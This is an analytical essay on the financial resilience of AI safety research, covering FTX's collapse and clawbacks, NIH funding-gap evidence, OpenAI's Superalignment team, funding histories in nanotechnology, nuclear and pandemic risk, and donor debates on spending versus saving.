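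The direct loss to AI safety was therefore around $30 million, plus whatever the fund would have given later. That was still a large sum for the field, whose biggest donor gave about $46 million in 2023.

### Demands for repayment

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk. Under American bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments that the company made as part of a fraud in the two years before it failed. A charity can face such a claim, called a clawback, even if it has spent the money as promised.

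The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and began with the largest. In a 2024 forum post about the legal work of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Molly reported that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits, across all of FTX's charitable causes, without going to court. The lawyers thought the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but many people with grants below $50,000 still received letters. Nobody outside the estate knew the cut-off, so a researcher holding a $30,000 grant could not tell whether it was safe to spend.

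### Three grantees

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had received $1.25 million from FTX and spent little of it. The center's *Funding from FTX* explains that it set the money aside because it believed FTX's customers or creditors had a moral claim to it, and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy granted the center the same amount in November 2022. By 2024 the center had returned FTX's money, minus its legal and administrative costs.

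The Center for AI Safety had more at stake. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, and that the FTX estate asked a court in October 2023 for permission to demand the center's records. The center had kept working in the months before that. Open Philanthropy gave it $4 million in April 2023, and in May the center published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

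Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs two online forums where much alignment research first appears, had the hardest time. It had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million from FTX before the bankruptcy. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. It offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and later sued. Open Philanthropy declined to fund repayments. Lightcone was still operating in late 2024, but in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* it appealed for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months and blamed "a shifting funding landscape".

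All three organisations survived, which is partly why their stories are easy to find. Someone who quit a job in summer 2022 on the promise of a grant and went back to ordinary software work that winter would have left almost no record. There seems to be no count of such people.

### Emergency money and a higher bar

Other funders reacted within weeks. Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees but warned that it would apply its usual standards and might reject a sizeable fraction. Jaan Tallinn doubled the budgets of the volunteers who approve rapid grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These volunteers number about 20 and have roughly $4 million between them, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Only charities and projects hosted by charities could apply, which excluded many of the individuals regrantors had supported.

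Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The fall in Meta's shares was one reason. In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It lifted the pause less than two months later.

During the pause, its staff ranked nearly every grant they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, to work out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. They estimated that 40% to 70% of the money they had given would have met the new standard, with a best guess of 55%. An applicant could therefore have won a grant in 2021 and been turned away in 2023 with an equally good proposal.

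Yet Open Philanthropy's total giving did not fall. It recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, and expected to exceed $700 million in 2023. It did this by giving away a larger share of its remaining assets. Its bar for funding rose because more people were applying, including those FTX had left without funding. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how a funding squeeze affects applicants.

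The squeeze also affected donors that relied on Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its guaranteed support with an offer to give $2 for every $1 the fund raised elsewhere, up to $3.5 million.

### ChatGPT appeared 19 days later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so expectations of AI rose sharply just as AI safety lost a major donor. New funding soon followed. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation set up a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, and Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of it. Leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund that October, and OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants in December. The Survival and Flourishing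 Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, about as much as the Future Fund had awarded.

Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT, but the British taskforce and the companies' grants probably would not have. AI safety recovered from the loss of FTX's funding while interest in AI was growing every month, so its recovery is weak evidence about what would happen if donors withdrew because AI had disappointed them.

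In other ways the collapse was harsher than an ordinary fall in share prices. Grantees had to deal with lawyers as well as a loss of income, and the fraud damaged the reputation of the whole effective altruism movement. Technology shares had also been falling throughout 2022, so the remaining donors were poorer when grantees most needed them.

### Late grants in American medical research

It is hard to tell how many people FTX's collapse drove out of the field, because there is no similar group that kept its funding. Medical research in the United States offers a better comparison. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies the R01, the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and then the head of the laboratory applies to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late, for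 example because Congress has not passed a budget.

Tham and colleagues studied only grants that the NIH renewed. Between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth of these had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of the gaps lasted 88 days or longer. The researchers used payroll records from 33 universities to identify everyone in each laboratory, then followed them through tax and employment records.

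They compared how people's employment changed after a grant was due to expire in laboratories whose money came late and in those whose money came on time. If the share of people with no American job rose by 7.5 percentage points in the on-time group and 10.5 points in the late group, the effect of the funding gap would be the difference, 3 points. They found an effect of about that size for laboratories with a single R01, an increase of nearly 40%. It lasted at least five years.

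| People in laboratories with a gap | Change in the chance of having no job in the US |
|---|---|
| All staff, one R01 | up 3 points |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, one R01 | up 6.1 points |
| Professors, one R01 | no detectable change |
| All staff, more than one R01 | no detectable change |

Census records suggest that about half of the additional people without American jobs had left the country. Most also published less than before, so they had not simply continued their research abroad. Among people who kept working in the United States, those from the interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than their peers.

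Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, probably because nobody in the laboratory knows at the time how long a gap will last. One laboratory head interviewed worked at a university that had to give staff six months' warning if their funding was not secure. Another lost a technician who had found a new job by the time the money came. Universities sometimes offer temporary funding, but the people interviewed considered it too small to save jobs.

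The evidence suggests that the missing money caused these results, though the interrupted laboratories could have been weaker to begin with. A renewal application that has to be resubmitted is more likely to end in a gap, but the results held when Tham and colleagues accounted for the number of attempts. The two groups had also been following similar paths before the grants expired, and laboratories with several grants showed no effect.

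A rise of 3 points is still small in absolute terms, since it means the gap pushed about 3 people in 100 out of the American workforce. But every laboratory in the study eventually got its money, whereas the loss of a donor such as FTX is permanent. The study can't show how much worse a permanent loss would be.

The most useful result for AI safety is probably that laboratories with more than one R01 could move salaries to another budget until the first grant was renewed, much as the Alignment Research Center could turn to other supporters. A second donor would protect an AI safety group less well if both donors had made their money from the same AI companies. The two R01s also came from the same agency, but a delay to one did not usually mean a delay to the other.

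### Changing subject, and training too many people

Researchers who lose a grant may also stay in science and change subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how willing scientists are to change subject for funding. The NIH sometimes reserves money for topics it chooses, and Myers compared these topics with potential applicants' previous work. Scientists mostly applied for funding on topics close to their existing work. Attracting people whose work was even slightly further away required a substantial increase in funding.

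This reluctance would slow the loss of researchers from AI safety after a cut, because they would look for other ways to pay for the same work. It would also slow a recovery, because someone who had spent three years on another subject would have to give up new projects and collaborators, and a grant as large as the old one might not bring them back. Myers studied medical scientists, many of whom had laboratories full of specialised equipment. An alignment researcher who works with language models can move to ordinary AI research, and perhaps back again, more easily.

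A field can run into trouble when its budget merely stops growing. In *Falling Behind?* (2014), Michael Teitelbaum describes five rounds of alarm, boom and bust in American science and engineering since the Second World War. Typically, people warn of a shortage of scientists, the government pays to train more, and the new scientists graduate after the growth in funding has ended. The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, to about $27 billion, and then almost stopped growing. Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories expecting the growth to continue. Applications kept rising, and the share that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

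Suppose a field employs 1,000 people, 50 of whom leave each year, and is growing by 30% a year. It needs 350 recruits this year, 300 for new posts and 50 to replace leavers. If its budget stops growing, it needs only 50. Training programmes designed for the boom will still produce 350, so six in seven trainees will not find a post, even though the budget was not cut.

AI safety may be heading for this problem, since its grants roughly tripled in 2026. But it can adjust faster than medicine, because many people enter through courses and fellowships that last weeks or months. Doctoral students need funding for longer, and the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship, for example, pays for up to five years.

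### How exposed AI safety staff are

The field is small enough for a modest number of departures to matter. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, some 600 of them on technical research. The total must be higher after a year of rapidly growing grants. If 300 of these people were early-career staff in groups with a single funder, and a funding gap affected them as it affected the NIH's trainees, it would push out about 18 people, the equivalent of one medium-sized research group.

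No survey shows how many AI safety researchers live on short grants, but grant sizes give some idea. BlueDot Impact's grants in 2026 averaged about $7,200, enough to support one person for a month or two. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund used to be about $25,000. Redwood Research has enough money for two years and Epoch AI for three. A 90-day funding gap would hardly affect either organisation, but it could end the career of someone on a small grant.

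The medical comparison fits worst on pay. NIH staff who lost their place earned less afterwards, whereas someone who leaves a safety nonprofit that pays under $120,000 can often earn more. Rough estimates from 2024 put median salaries at about $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. If donors lost money while AI companies were still hiring, AI safety groups might lose their best-qualified people first, and those people would be better off. If the slump also hit the companies, fewer people would have a better job to move to.

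Government institutes could find it easier to keep staff in such a slump. They struggle now mostly because of the boom, as employers with more money keep recruiting their experts. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The British institute lost its chief scientist to Resolution. A civil service salary is more attractive when companies are cutting jobs, as long as the government doesn't cut the institute too.

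### OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI companies can dissolve safety teams for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of money. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. One of the team's first experiments tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

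The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week that OpenAI presented its new model, GPT-4o, and the company moved the remaining members to its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI was growing quickly and had plenty of money, so the dispute was about priorities. A downturn would add financial pressure to the strong reasons the company already had during the boom to put products first.

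Most of the members whose later careers are public stayed in AI. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar research, and several former colleagues, including Collin Burns, also went there. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed a month before the team ended, started an investment fund. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to another AI start-up six months later.

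The AI safety field therefore kept much of the team's expertise that OpenAI lost. OpenAI's loss matters because researchers can usually study a company's most advanced unreleased models only while they work there. Leike's new job at Anthropic gave him access to its models instead of OpenAI's.

The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic in 2026 also came during a boom, so a company's rising revenue doesn't guarantee that its safety staff will stay. People who resign over safety are probably among those most willing to object to a risky decision, so a company may lose more than the number of departures indicates. They may do more good outside the company if the public or government listens to them.

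### What comes back, and when

An organisation can replace lost funding within weeks if another donor already knows it, as the Alignment Research Center did with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone, which had spent its FTX grant and had weaker backing, needed most of a year to get out of debt. The largest donor's AI safety grants took about two years to rise well above their 2023 level, helped by a recovery in technology shares that nobody could have counted on.

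People come back more slowly. The NIH figures show no recovery within five years among those who dropped out of the American workforce, most of whom were at the start of their careers. AI safety researchers might return sooner because their skills stay in demand, but some of them expect very powerful AI to arrive in less than five years.

A dispersed team is even harder to restore. More than two years after the Superalignment team ended, its former members were working for competing companies, under confidentiality agreements that limit what they can tell one another. A new donor could pay all their salaries and still be unable to give them access to the models they used to work on.

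## What happened to risk research in other fields when interest fell

AI safety researchers have lost donors, but they have never had to keep working during a long decline in interest in their subject. Researchers who study the dangers of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons and pandemics have all had to find money after the public lost interest or a major funder left.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how Americans typically respond to a social problem, using pollution as the example. Downs divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

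1. The problem exists, and some specialists are alarmed, but most people ignore it.
2. The public discovers the problem and enthusiastically sets out to solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

Downs argued that a problem in the fifth stage still gets more attention and effort than it did in the first, because organisations founded when public interest was highest keep working on it. If the same is true of AI, a slump in interest would leave safety research better off than before the boom.

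Downs relied on impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea against 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. A larger share of this later activity involved replacing existing organisations. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

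The 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "decades" differ in length. The 1930s figures cover less than seven years and the 1970s figures more than twelve. Peters and Hogwood count transport as more active after its peak in the 1960s, but it had about 1.8 changes a year afterwards, compared with 2.2 a year before. Defence and welfare were more active after their peaks even when measured per year. Abolishing an agency also counts as activity, so the figures show that governments kept returning to a subject, but not that they kept spending money on it.

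### Promises and disasters

Whether a cycle of interest starts with a disaster or a promise affects how it ends. People drawn by a promise are thinking about what they might gain, so they lose interest if products disappoint. Funding for research on the technology's dangers may rise and fall with funding for its development.

After a disaster, people are thinking about harm that has already happened, so their interest fades with time, not because a product disappoints them. They also tend to pay for protection against the last disaster, which may not resemble the next one. Peters and Hogwood add that some crises are too large to follow Downs's pattern. For example, the high cost of winning the Second World War did not make people lose interest in it.

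People became interested in nanotechnology mainly because of its promises, whereas pandemic research gets attention mainly because of disasters. Promises and disasters have both helped AI safety, which gained a larger audience from the launch of ChatGPT and from the breach at Hugging Face.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the closest test of whether safety funding follows hype about a technology, because the same government programme paid for both development and safety research. Nanotechnology means making and using materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials this small can be unusually strong or reactive, which makes them useful but could also make them harmful to factory workers who breathe them in.

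The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a field with "golden" promises, whose name had come to cover existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Risks had played only a minor part in these expectations but were becoming more important. The president's science adviser and budget director soon responded with a memo, quoted in EHS Today's *Official*, that told agencies to give "high priority" to research on health and the environment.

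The table compares the initiative's total budget with the nanotechnology budgets of two agencies that protect people from hazards, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The figures up to 2014 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2014), and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

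| Fiscal year | Whole initiative | NIOSH and EPA | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $1,200m | $10m | 0.8% |
| 2006 | $1,351m | $9m | 0.7% |
| 2007 | $1,425m | $15m | 1.1% |
| 2008 | $1,554m | $19m | 1.2% |
| 2009 | $1,702m | $18m | 1.1% |
| 2010 | $1,913m | $26m | 1.4% |
| 2011 | $1,847m | $27m | 1.5% |
| 2012 | $1,857m | $28m | 1.5% |
| 2013 | $1,550m | $25m | 1.6% |
| 2014 (estimate) | $1,538m | $27m | 1.7% |
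| 2024 | $2,248m | $15m | 0.7% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122m | $11m | 0.5% |
| 2026 (president's request) | $1,449m | $3m | 0.2% |

Between 2005 and 2010, the two agencies' budgets grew faster than the initiative's as a whole. The initiative's budget then fell by a fifth in four years while the agencies' budgets stayed level, much as fuel cell activity held up after press coverage fell. But by 2024 the initiative's budget had passed its 2010 level, without adjusting for inflation, and the two agencies had lost more than 40% of their 2014 funding. Most of that loss was at the EPA, whose nanotechnology budget fell from $15.5 million to $4.3 million.

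The two agencies' budgets cover only part of the spending on safety research, because other agencies fund it too. Across the government, safety research received more than $350 million from 2005 to 2010, counting the amount requested for 2010. That is roughly $58 million a year, or 4% of the initiative's funding. In 2024 the government spent $54 million, or 2.4%, on "responsible development", the category that now includes this research. After inflation, the yearly amount had fallen by about a third. These totals are imprecise. GAO's *Nanotechnology*, a report from Congress's audit office, found that safety funding had increased but that the quality of the data was uncertain.

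The fall after 2010 is also a poor proxy for a collapse of hype. The Defense Department accounted for more than 80% of the drop between 2012 and 2013, so one department's decisions, or a change in what it counted as nanotechnology, could explain most of it. The rest of the initiative shrank by only about 8% between 2010 and 2014. Congress did seem to lose interest, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) notes that the House passed the founding law by 405 votes to 19 in 2003, but that Congress had not renewed the law's spending authorisations after they ran out in 2008, despite several attempts.

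Funding continued because each agency pays for nanotechnology out of its ordinary budget, not from a central fund. The parts of the 2003 law without an expiry date also remained in force, including a requirement for an annual report, which the government was still publishing in 2026. A working group of officials on environmental and health risks continued too, although the initiative had eliminated its group on public engagement by 2014.

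Most of the people who kept studying nanotechnology's risks did so as part of a broader job. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* (2023), NIOSH was still studying how inhaling nanomaterials affects workers, and the EPA needed research to enforce laws on chemicals and pesticides. Both agencies and the Consumer Product Safety Commission also began examining the fine particles emitted by 3D printers. University research looked less secure. The National Science Foundation planned to support two centres on nanotechnology's environmental effects in 2019, but only one in 2020.

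Some of the decline may have been reasonable. Peters and Hogwood say one reason organisations close is "problem exhaustion", meaning that their work is no longer needed. For instance, scientists who tested products containing tiny silver particles found that cutting, washing and scratching the products released no free particles. A few such results can't show that nanotechnology is safe, but they mean that lower spending is not necessarily neglect.

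The president's request for 2026 would be much harder to explain this way. It would cut funding for the whole initiative by 32% from 2025 and for responsible development by 68%, and it would eliminate funding for NIOSH's nanotechnology work. Congress decides how much agencies receive, but the request shows that an administration can try to end long-established safety work while promoting nanotechnology as essential to American leadership.

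AI safety differs from nanotechnology safety in two main ways. Toxicologists already had methods for testing small particles, and government agencies were already responsible for workplaces and chemicals, whereas AI safety researchers are still developing many of their methods and few agencies have a comparable duty. Nanotechnology safety research also depended on taxpayers rather than on donors whose wealth rose with the industry, so a fall in nanotechnology shares would have had little direct effect on it.

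### Nuclear weapons

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, started funding work on international security in 1984, when fear of nuclear war was widespread. It continued for almost forty years, long after the Cold War ended and most people stopped worrying. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its spending at $460 million over three decades, followed by another $100 million between 2015 and 2020.

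In early 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million programme. It estimated that it had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for independent groups working on nuclear issues. Based on its published totals, the share appears to be about 35%, since it gave about $17 million a year from 2015 to 2020, out of about $47 million a year in philanthropic funding for nuclear security. The two figures may differ because they count different organisations and grants.

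MacArthur chose to leave the nuclear field rather than being forced out by a crash. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says that the programme always had a time limit and that a review had concluded it would not meet its ambitious goals in time. But the foundation's own evaluation says that the programme ended earlier than planned. The nuclear danger also remained, and Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* points to worsening relations between Washington and both Moscow and Beijing, and to four pairs of rival nuclear powers. A funder can therefore give up on a worsening problem if the work seems to be achieving too little.

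The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes how grantees fared as its funding ended, based on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. The final programme gave ten established organisations, such as think tanks, $12.8 million to spend flexibly while they looked for other donors. All ten tried to raise money, and nearly half replaced at least some of MacArthur's funding. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

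The foundation had spent $5.5 million on bringing new people into the field, but a few of the organisations it funded reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to become established. These are a few organisations' observations rather than a count of departures, but they fit the evidence from American medical research, where late grants pushed out junior staff but had no detectable effect on professors.

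The evaluation has other limits. MacArthur published it, and about half the interviews were with MacArthur's own grantees. The interviews also ended only months after the programme did, so they would miss any organisation that survived for a year or two on its last grants and then closed.

Toma (2022) expected new funders such as Longview Philanthropy to fill part of the gap, and estimated that about $5 million a year would remain unfilled after 2023. Toma still considered the field badly neglected, and argued that large, multi-year grants allow new approaches that small, restricted ones do not. According to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding*, grantees said nuclear security was having the most trouble of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

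The comparison with AI safety mainly illustrates the risk of relying on one donor. Governments spend perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risks, so MacArthur's departure removed only a small part of the total effort, but it did much more damage to independent groups that can criticise governments. Philanthropy pays for a much larger share of the work in AI safety. However, an AI safety researcher who loses a grant can often find work at an AI company, while an arms control specialist has no equally rich industry to join.

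### Pandemics

Pandemic funding rises fastest once a pandemic has started, and it can quickly fall again, as one American agency's spending during COVID-19 shows. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies. The National Science and Technology Council lists BARDA's extra investments in products involving nanotechnology, probably largely because some COVID-19 vaccines use tiny fat particles to carry genetic instructions into cells.

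| Fiscal year | BARDA's nanotechnology-related spending | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | No entry for BARDA in the initiative's budget | – |
| 2020 | $2.9bn | Supplemental |
| 2021 | $1.7bn | Supplemental |
| 2022 | $350m | Supplemental |
| 2024 | $2.1m | Regular |
| 2025 | $0 (estimate) | Regular |

The extra money fell by 88% in two years. It was only a small part of what governments spent on the pandemic, and it paid for both preparing for future outbreaks and responding to the current one. A government that has bought enough vaccine should stop buying it, so a steep fall after an emergency does not show that officials have forgotten the danger. Steady spending on disease monitoring, laboratories and trained staff would be a better measure of preparedness, because those have to be in place before an outbreak.

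BARDA outlasted the fears that led Congress to create it in 2006, after outbreaks of SARS and bird flu had made a pandemic seem more likely. When COVID-19 arrived fourteen years later, the agency already knew how to fund vaccine development. It could spend billions of dollars quickly because the government had kept it running when few people were thinking about pandemics.

Disease outbreaks recur, and governments see again each time why they need specialists. AI safety can't count on the same pattern. AI has caused incidents, but none on the scale of COVID-19, and safety researchers hope to prevent the kind of disaster that would show why their work is needed. Money that arrives after a disaster could also be too late. BARDA could help develop a vaccine after the virus had spread, but people who had lost control of a very capable AI system might not have a chance to recover.

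### Did the institutions outlast the attention?

The dates of peak interest in this table are approximate. The nanotechnology dates are based on laws and budgets rather than a count of news stories, and the funding in each column covers different kinds of work.

| | Nanotechnology safety | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest interest | About 2003–2010 | Early 1980s | 2020–2021 |
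| Earlier funding | $26m for NIOSH and EPA in 2010 | About $17m a year from MacArthur, 2015–2020 | $2.9bn in extra BARDA money in 2020 |
| Later funding | $15m for the same agencies in 2024 | No new MacArthur grants after 2022 | $350m in extra BARDA money in 2022 |
| Who kept working | Mainly government health and safety agencies | Governments and established think tanks | BARDA and other public agencies |
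| What supported them | Ordinary agency budgets and existing laws | Government money and the remaining donors | A permanent agency |

Downs's claim holds best for government bodies. The nanotechnology working group and BARDA both long outlasted the excitement or fear that led to their creation. But an organisation can survive and still lose much of its ability to do its work, which a count of surviving institutions would miss. The EPA still had a nanotechnology safety programme in 2024, but with about a quarter of its 2014 budget.

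Organisations can also survive by changing their purpose, as the many replacements Peters and Hogwood found suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute began as a temporary taskforce and has changed its name more than once. A government that lost interest in catastrophic risks might keep the institute open but ask it to work mainly on fraud or cybersecurity.

Private funding is less secure. MacArthur's support lasted for decades after nuclear fear had peaked, which fits Downs's claim, but the foundation could end it without asking a legislature. Coefficient Giving supplies a larger share of AI safety grants than MacArthur did of philanthropic money for nuclear security. If it stopped funding the field, AI safety researchers could do worse than the nuclear think tanks, which had about three years' notice and a final round of flexible grants. Even with that help, more than half of the ten established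 organisations had not replaced the money by the time of the evaluation.

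## How the work could be kept going through a downturn

MacArthur gave the nuclear think tanks about three years' notice before ending their funding, but AI safety groups would get almost no warning of a crash in AI shares. Donors and researchers would have to arrange any protection beforehand, while money is plentiful. Every form of protection involves a trade-off; money held in reserve for 2028, for example, can't fund research in 2026.

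### Spend now or hold money back

Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, has chosen to spend quickly. It thinks transformative AI may arrive soon, and values money today above money in two years. More than half of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026.

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would use up their fortune instead of preserving it. She regrets past delays. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but held off, partly to gather more data, and she thinks it acted too slowly.

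Alexander Berger gives another reason in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026. If much more money is coming, the most cost-effective funding gaps may soon be filled, so donors who have cash now can do unusual good by funding work until that money arrives. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that some opportunities expire. Politicians were settling their positions on AI in 2026, and a new organisation needs years to earn officials' trust, so money that arrives in 2028 can't buy the same influence.

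The best-known case for saving comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that a draft of his suggests a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30% to 50%. MacAskill argues that AI investments could earn very high returns, and that during an intelligence explosion donors could buy AI labour that fully replaces human researchers. He and a colleague, Mia Taylor, discuss the value of that labour in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). MacAskill also thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so a donor might do more by influencing which one comes about than by reducing the risk of extinction now.

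Carol N replies that other future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth would grow just as fast. A $1 billion donation this year might be half of all the funding. If the donor waited for the money to grow tenfold, everyone else's giving would also have grown tenfold, perhaps to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of it. A reader of the post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects that by then people will either have lost to AI or have plenty of money for the problem.

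Neither side is mainly planning for a slump. MacAskill's donor would hold AI shares, which would lose value in the crash that a reserve is meant to cover. Saving for a downturn means holding cash, government bonds or other assets that do not depend on AI companies, and accepting a lower return if the boom continues.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a crash is. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely it was that the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue would fall by around 80% within two years. One said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth much less if AI had slowed down.

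Carol N's rule is that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving. For a rough calculation, suppose a donor has $100 million in cash and other funders are giving $1.75 billion a year.

| What the donor does | What other funders give that year | Donor's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gives now | $1.75bn | 5.4% |
| Waits two years, and the boom continues | $3.5bn | 2.8% |
| Waits two years, and a crash cuts other giving by 80% | $0.35bn | 22% |

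With a 10% chance of the crash, waiting gives an average share of 4.7%, slightly worse than giving now. Waiting becomes better once the chance exceeds about 14%. If a dollar did only half as much good after the crash, the threshold would be about 32%.

The calculation leaves out what early grants achieve in the meantime, such as training people, and counting those benefits would favour spending now. It also assumes that the donor acts alone. If every funder kept a large reserve, a crash would do less damage and each reserve would be less valuable. The figures support keeping some cash when nearly every large funder is spending faster, but they are a poor argument for holding back most of a fortune.

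### How much money the field could use

Donors will have to hold some money for later, whatever they prefer, because a field can spend only so much well in a year. This limit, called absorptive capacity, depends on how many researchers, managers and grantmakers the field has. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, July 2026) models how much new money might reach AI safety and how much of it the field could use.

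The model starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. It then estimates how much of it they can sell, how much of that they will give away each year, and how much of their giving will go to AI safety, narrowly defined. The table shows the main scenario.

| Year | Money available for AI safety | Money the field could use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.41bn | – |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
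| 2033 | about $6.84bn | All of it, for the first time |
| 2035 | about $6.84bn | Up to $14.86bn |

The sudden rise in 2028 comes from assuming that both sources can sell their shares by then. Between 2028 and 2032, about $20 billion of roughly $34 billion would have to be held for later or spent on building the field's capacity. Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and the results are very sensitive to the assumptions. If Anthropic's founders owned one more percentage point of the company, yearly funding would rise by about $326 million.

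The model's starting figure for AI safety funding in 2025, $220 million, also conflicts with the grant data. Coefficient Giving alone reports $351 million for that year, and the rows in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $570 million. A narrower definition of AI safety might explain some of the gap.

The error matters because the 2028 capacity of $0.92 billion is 4.2 times the 2025 figure, and the same multiple of $570 million would be $2.4 billion. Manifund already expects about $1.85 billion of grants in 2026, twice the model's estimate of what the field could use well in 2028. Some of those grants cover several years and some money is counted twice, but unless these account for half the total, either funders are already giving too much or the model's capacity estimate is too low.

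If the model is roughly right, the field could survive a very large crash in 2028 without losing research that year. Halving the $6.84 billion would still leave almost four times what the field could use, and an 80% fall would leave $1.37 billion. Money would limit research again only if it fell by more than about 87%.

But this assumes that donors give on schedule, and they may not. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, points out in the Asterisk conversation that giving even among the wealthy has stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year. Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year for all causes assumes that donors give 10% of $370 billion. At 1.5%, the same fortunes would produce $5.6 billion. Ordinary reluctance to give could therefore reduce the expected donations by 85% even if share prices don't fall.

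Organisations that hire in 2027 because they expect money in 2028 would be badly exposed to either disappointment. At $200,000 a person, $6.84 billion would pay for about 34,000 people. Even if half of it went on computing, the rest would pay for about 17,000, compared with the roughly 1,100 who worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025.

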